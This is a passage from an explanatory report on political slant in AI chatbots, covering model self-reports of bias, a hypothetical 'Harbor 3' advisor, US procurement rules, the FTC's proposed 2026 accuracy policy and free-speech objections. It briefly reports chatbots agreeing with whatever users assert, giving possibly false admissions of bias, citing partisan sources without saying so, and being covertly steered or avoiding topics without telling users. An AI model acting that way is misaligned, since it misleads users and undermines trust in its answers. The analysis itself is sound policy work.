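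Claude agreed there was a pattern and traced it to the text it had learned from. Laws, official reports and journalism about insurance mostly use the vocabulary of the people who benefit, such as "protection" for a requirement and "gap" for its absence. Claude added that this wording hides the losers' interests, and proposed to describe each rule by who must do what and who pays.

This account is plausible, and it includes a topic, a direction and a cause, which is more than the companies' headline scores do. But the writer received it only after he had noticed the pattern himself. A user who hadn't noticed would have kept reading about value-adds without getting this explanation.

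A model's admission of bias might also be false. The model can't look up which training documents led it to choose a phrase, and chatbots often agree with what a user has just told them. One simple check would be to start a new conversation and accuse the same model of favouring insurers. If it agreed as readily, its admissions would be worthless as evidence.

A stricter test would compare a model's reports about its slant with measurements, topic by topic. Suppose Harbor 3 has learned from news stories that chatbots lean left, and so rates itself −2 on everything. It would be exactly right about immigration and wrong by 4 points about trade. An overall test might miss this, because a claim to lean somewhat left will often be correct for current models whether or not they can assess their own slant. A model's reports might also change with the user's politics, as its other answers can.

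A developer could avoid the problem by giving the chatbot the laboratory's results and instructing it to quote them when a user asks. The chatbot could then answer without any insight into itself, as long as its table of results was up to date.

Chatbots rarely disclose even simple facts about slant. In September 2026, NewsGuard audited 168 chatbot answers about elections and found that 81 (48.2%) cited partisan sites, but only one said so. Missing source labels should be easier to fix than a slant in the model's own wording. Software could check each link against an outside list and add a note such as "funded by a political party", though somebody would still have to decide which sites belong on the list.

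### What American rules allow

President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. The December 2025 guidance for agencies kept that exception. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, three digital rights advocacy groups, write in a joint comment (2026) that a vendor can also meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt.

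A slanted chatbot could therefore qualify for government use if its slant was easy to discover. A persona that an official picks from a labelled menu would probably qualify too, because the official asked for the slant.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a policy that would cover chatbots sold to the public. In July 2026, the FTC (2026) argued that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a chatbot's answers to serve "undisclosed ideological objectives". It bases this argument on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their products are designed to give accurate answers, and that users rely on this promise. A company breaks the promise if it secretly steers answers towards some other goal.

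*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that a company may avoid liability by truthfully disclosing its model's aims. The disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough. *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that the disclosure must be more prominent the further the steering departs from users' expectations. It also reports that the FTC cited data suggesting that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

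These rules arguably favour an advisor that discloses its slant over one that claims neutrality but has a hidden lean. The FTC objects to biases that "contradict explicit and implicit claims of accuracy and neutrality", in a passage quoted by the technology policy group TechFreedom (2026). A company that never claimed neutrality would give the FTC fewer grounds for this objection.

Even a neutral chatbot might need a notice, though. According to Spencer Fane, the FTC's examples of steering include avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. A chatbot that declines to discuss the rent cap could therefore fall under the policy, but probably wouldn't if it told users why it was declining.

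The policy isn't in force. The FTC's two commissioners voted to publish the proposal, and the public could comment until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), from the law firm BCLP, calls a policy statement the agency's least binding tool. The statement would explain how the FTC interprets existing law, and a court could disagree.

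### The free-speech objections

The American Civil Liberties Union (2026) argues that a developer who decides what a model may say is making editorial decisions, much as a newspaper does, and that the First Amendment protects those decisions. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the government may not regulate private speech to balance the marketplace of ideas. The ACLU accepts that the government can regulate AI that makes decisions about jobs, credit or housing, because discrimination is conduct and not speech.

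The ACLU objects to the proposal even when it is read as only a disclosure rule. Nobody can tell in advance how prominent a notice must be to "shift consumer expectations", so the FTC would have wide discretion over which developers to pursue. Courts have also repeatedly rejected laws that made online platforms state their views on divisive subjects.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its two co-signatories add that a chatbot becomes useful only after people choose which answers to reward, so there is no unaltered, truthful version that a developer could be accused of distorting. They also object that the FTC's examples, which include correcting "historical injustices" and promoting "equity", cast suspicion on one side. A later commission could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines.

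The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's dislike of differing state laws on AI. But its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) warns of a "Pandora's Box" if a federal agency starts policing the speech of algorithms. The Cato Institute also urged the FTC to use Section 5 with restraint.

According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That reply is strong when a company has broken a specific promise, but weaker when the FTC infers the promise from people's use of chatbots to solve problems.

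Some of these critics are open to disclosure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signatories distinguish facts about a product from a confession that the company puts ideology ahead of accuracy. They think the government might be able to require companies to publish their training sources or system prompts. The prompt already exists, so publishing it doesn't force anyone to take a side. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some transparency about system prompts. They would wait before requiring test results, because researchers still dispute how well the tests measure what they are meant to measure.

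Harbor's label would fall between these cases. The version number and test date are facts, but the score of −2.0 on immigration depends on a disputed choice of zero point, so a court might reject a law requiring Harbor to print it. Harbor could still publish the score voluntarily, and a developer that wants to sell a slanted advisor has a reason to do so.

### What the rules leave undefined

The FTC's proposal covers a model's aims, but users need to know how it answers. Disclosing a system prompt has the same limitation. It would show that Harbor had told its chatbot to respect property rights, but not any lean the chatbot acquired in training or how far its answers moved. Gab described Arya's conservative aims openly, but users would still have misjudged many of its answers. Existing law may help. The FTC requires companies to have evidence for claims about their products, so a company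 that advertised a conservative chatbot might have to show that its answers were conservative.

It is less clear how the rules treat accidental leans. The procurement order covers judgements that developers encode intentionally, and Arnold & Porter read the FTC as concerned with deliberate steering rather than errors caused by the limits of the technology. But developers probably didn't choose most of their models' leans. It isn't clear whether a lean becomes deliberate once the developer has measured it and released the model anyway. If it does, companies would have a reason to avoid measuring their models' leans.

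Arnold & Porter expect AI companies to argue that the proposal doesn't clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives". These terms are easiest to apply to settled facts. A chatbot that gives tenants' security more weight than owners' rights hasn't made an inaccurate statement, and the FTC hasn't explained whether that weighting would be an ideological objective.

The proposal also doesn't settle how large a lean must be before a company has to disclose it, how often the notice should appear, or what happens when another organization adapts the model. If a tenants' union built its own advisor on Harbor 3 and changed the instructions, Harbor's housing score of +1.5 would no longer describe the answers. The union would need to have its version measured, and it is much less likely than Harbor to have the money.
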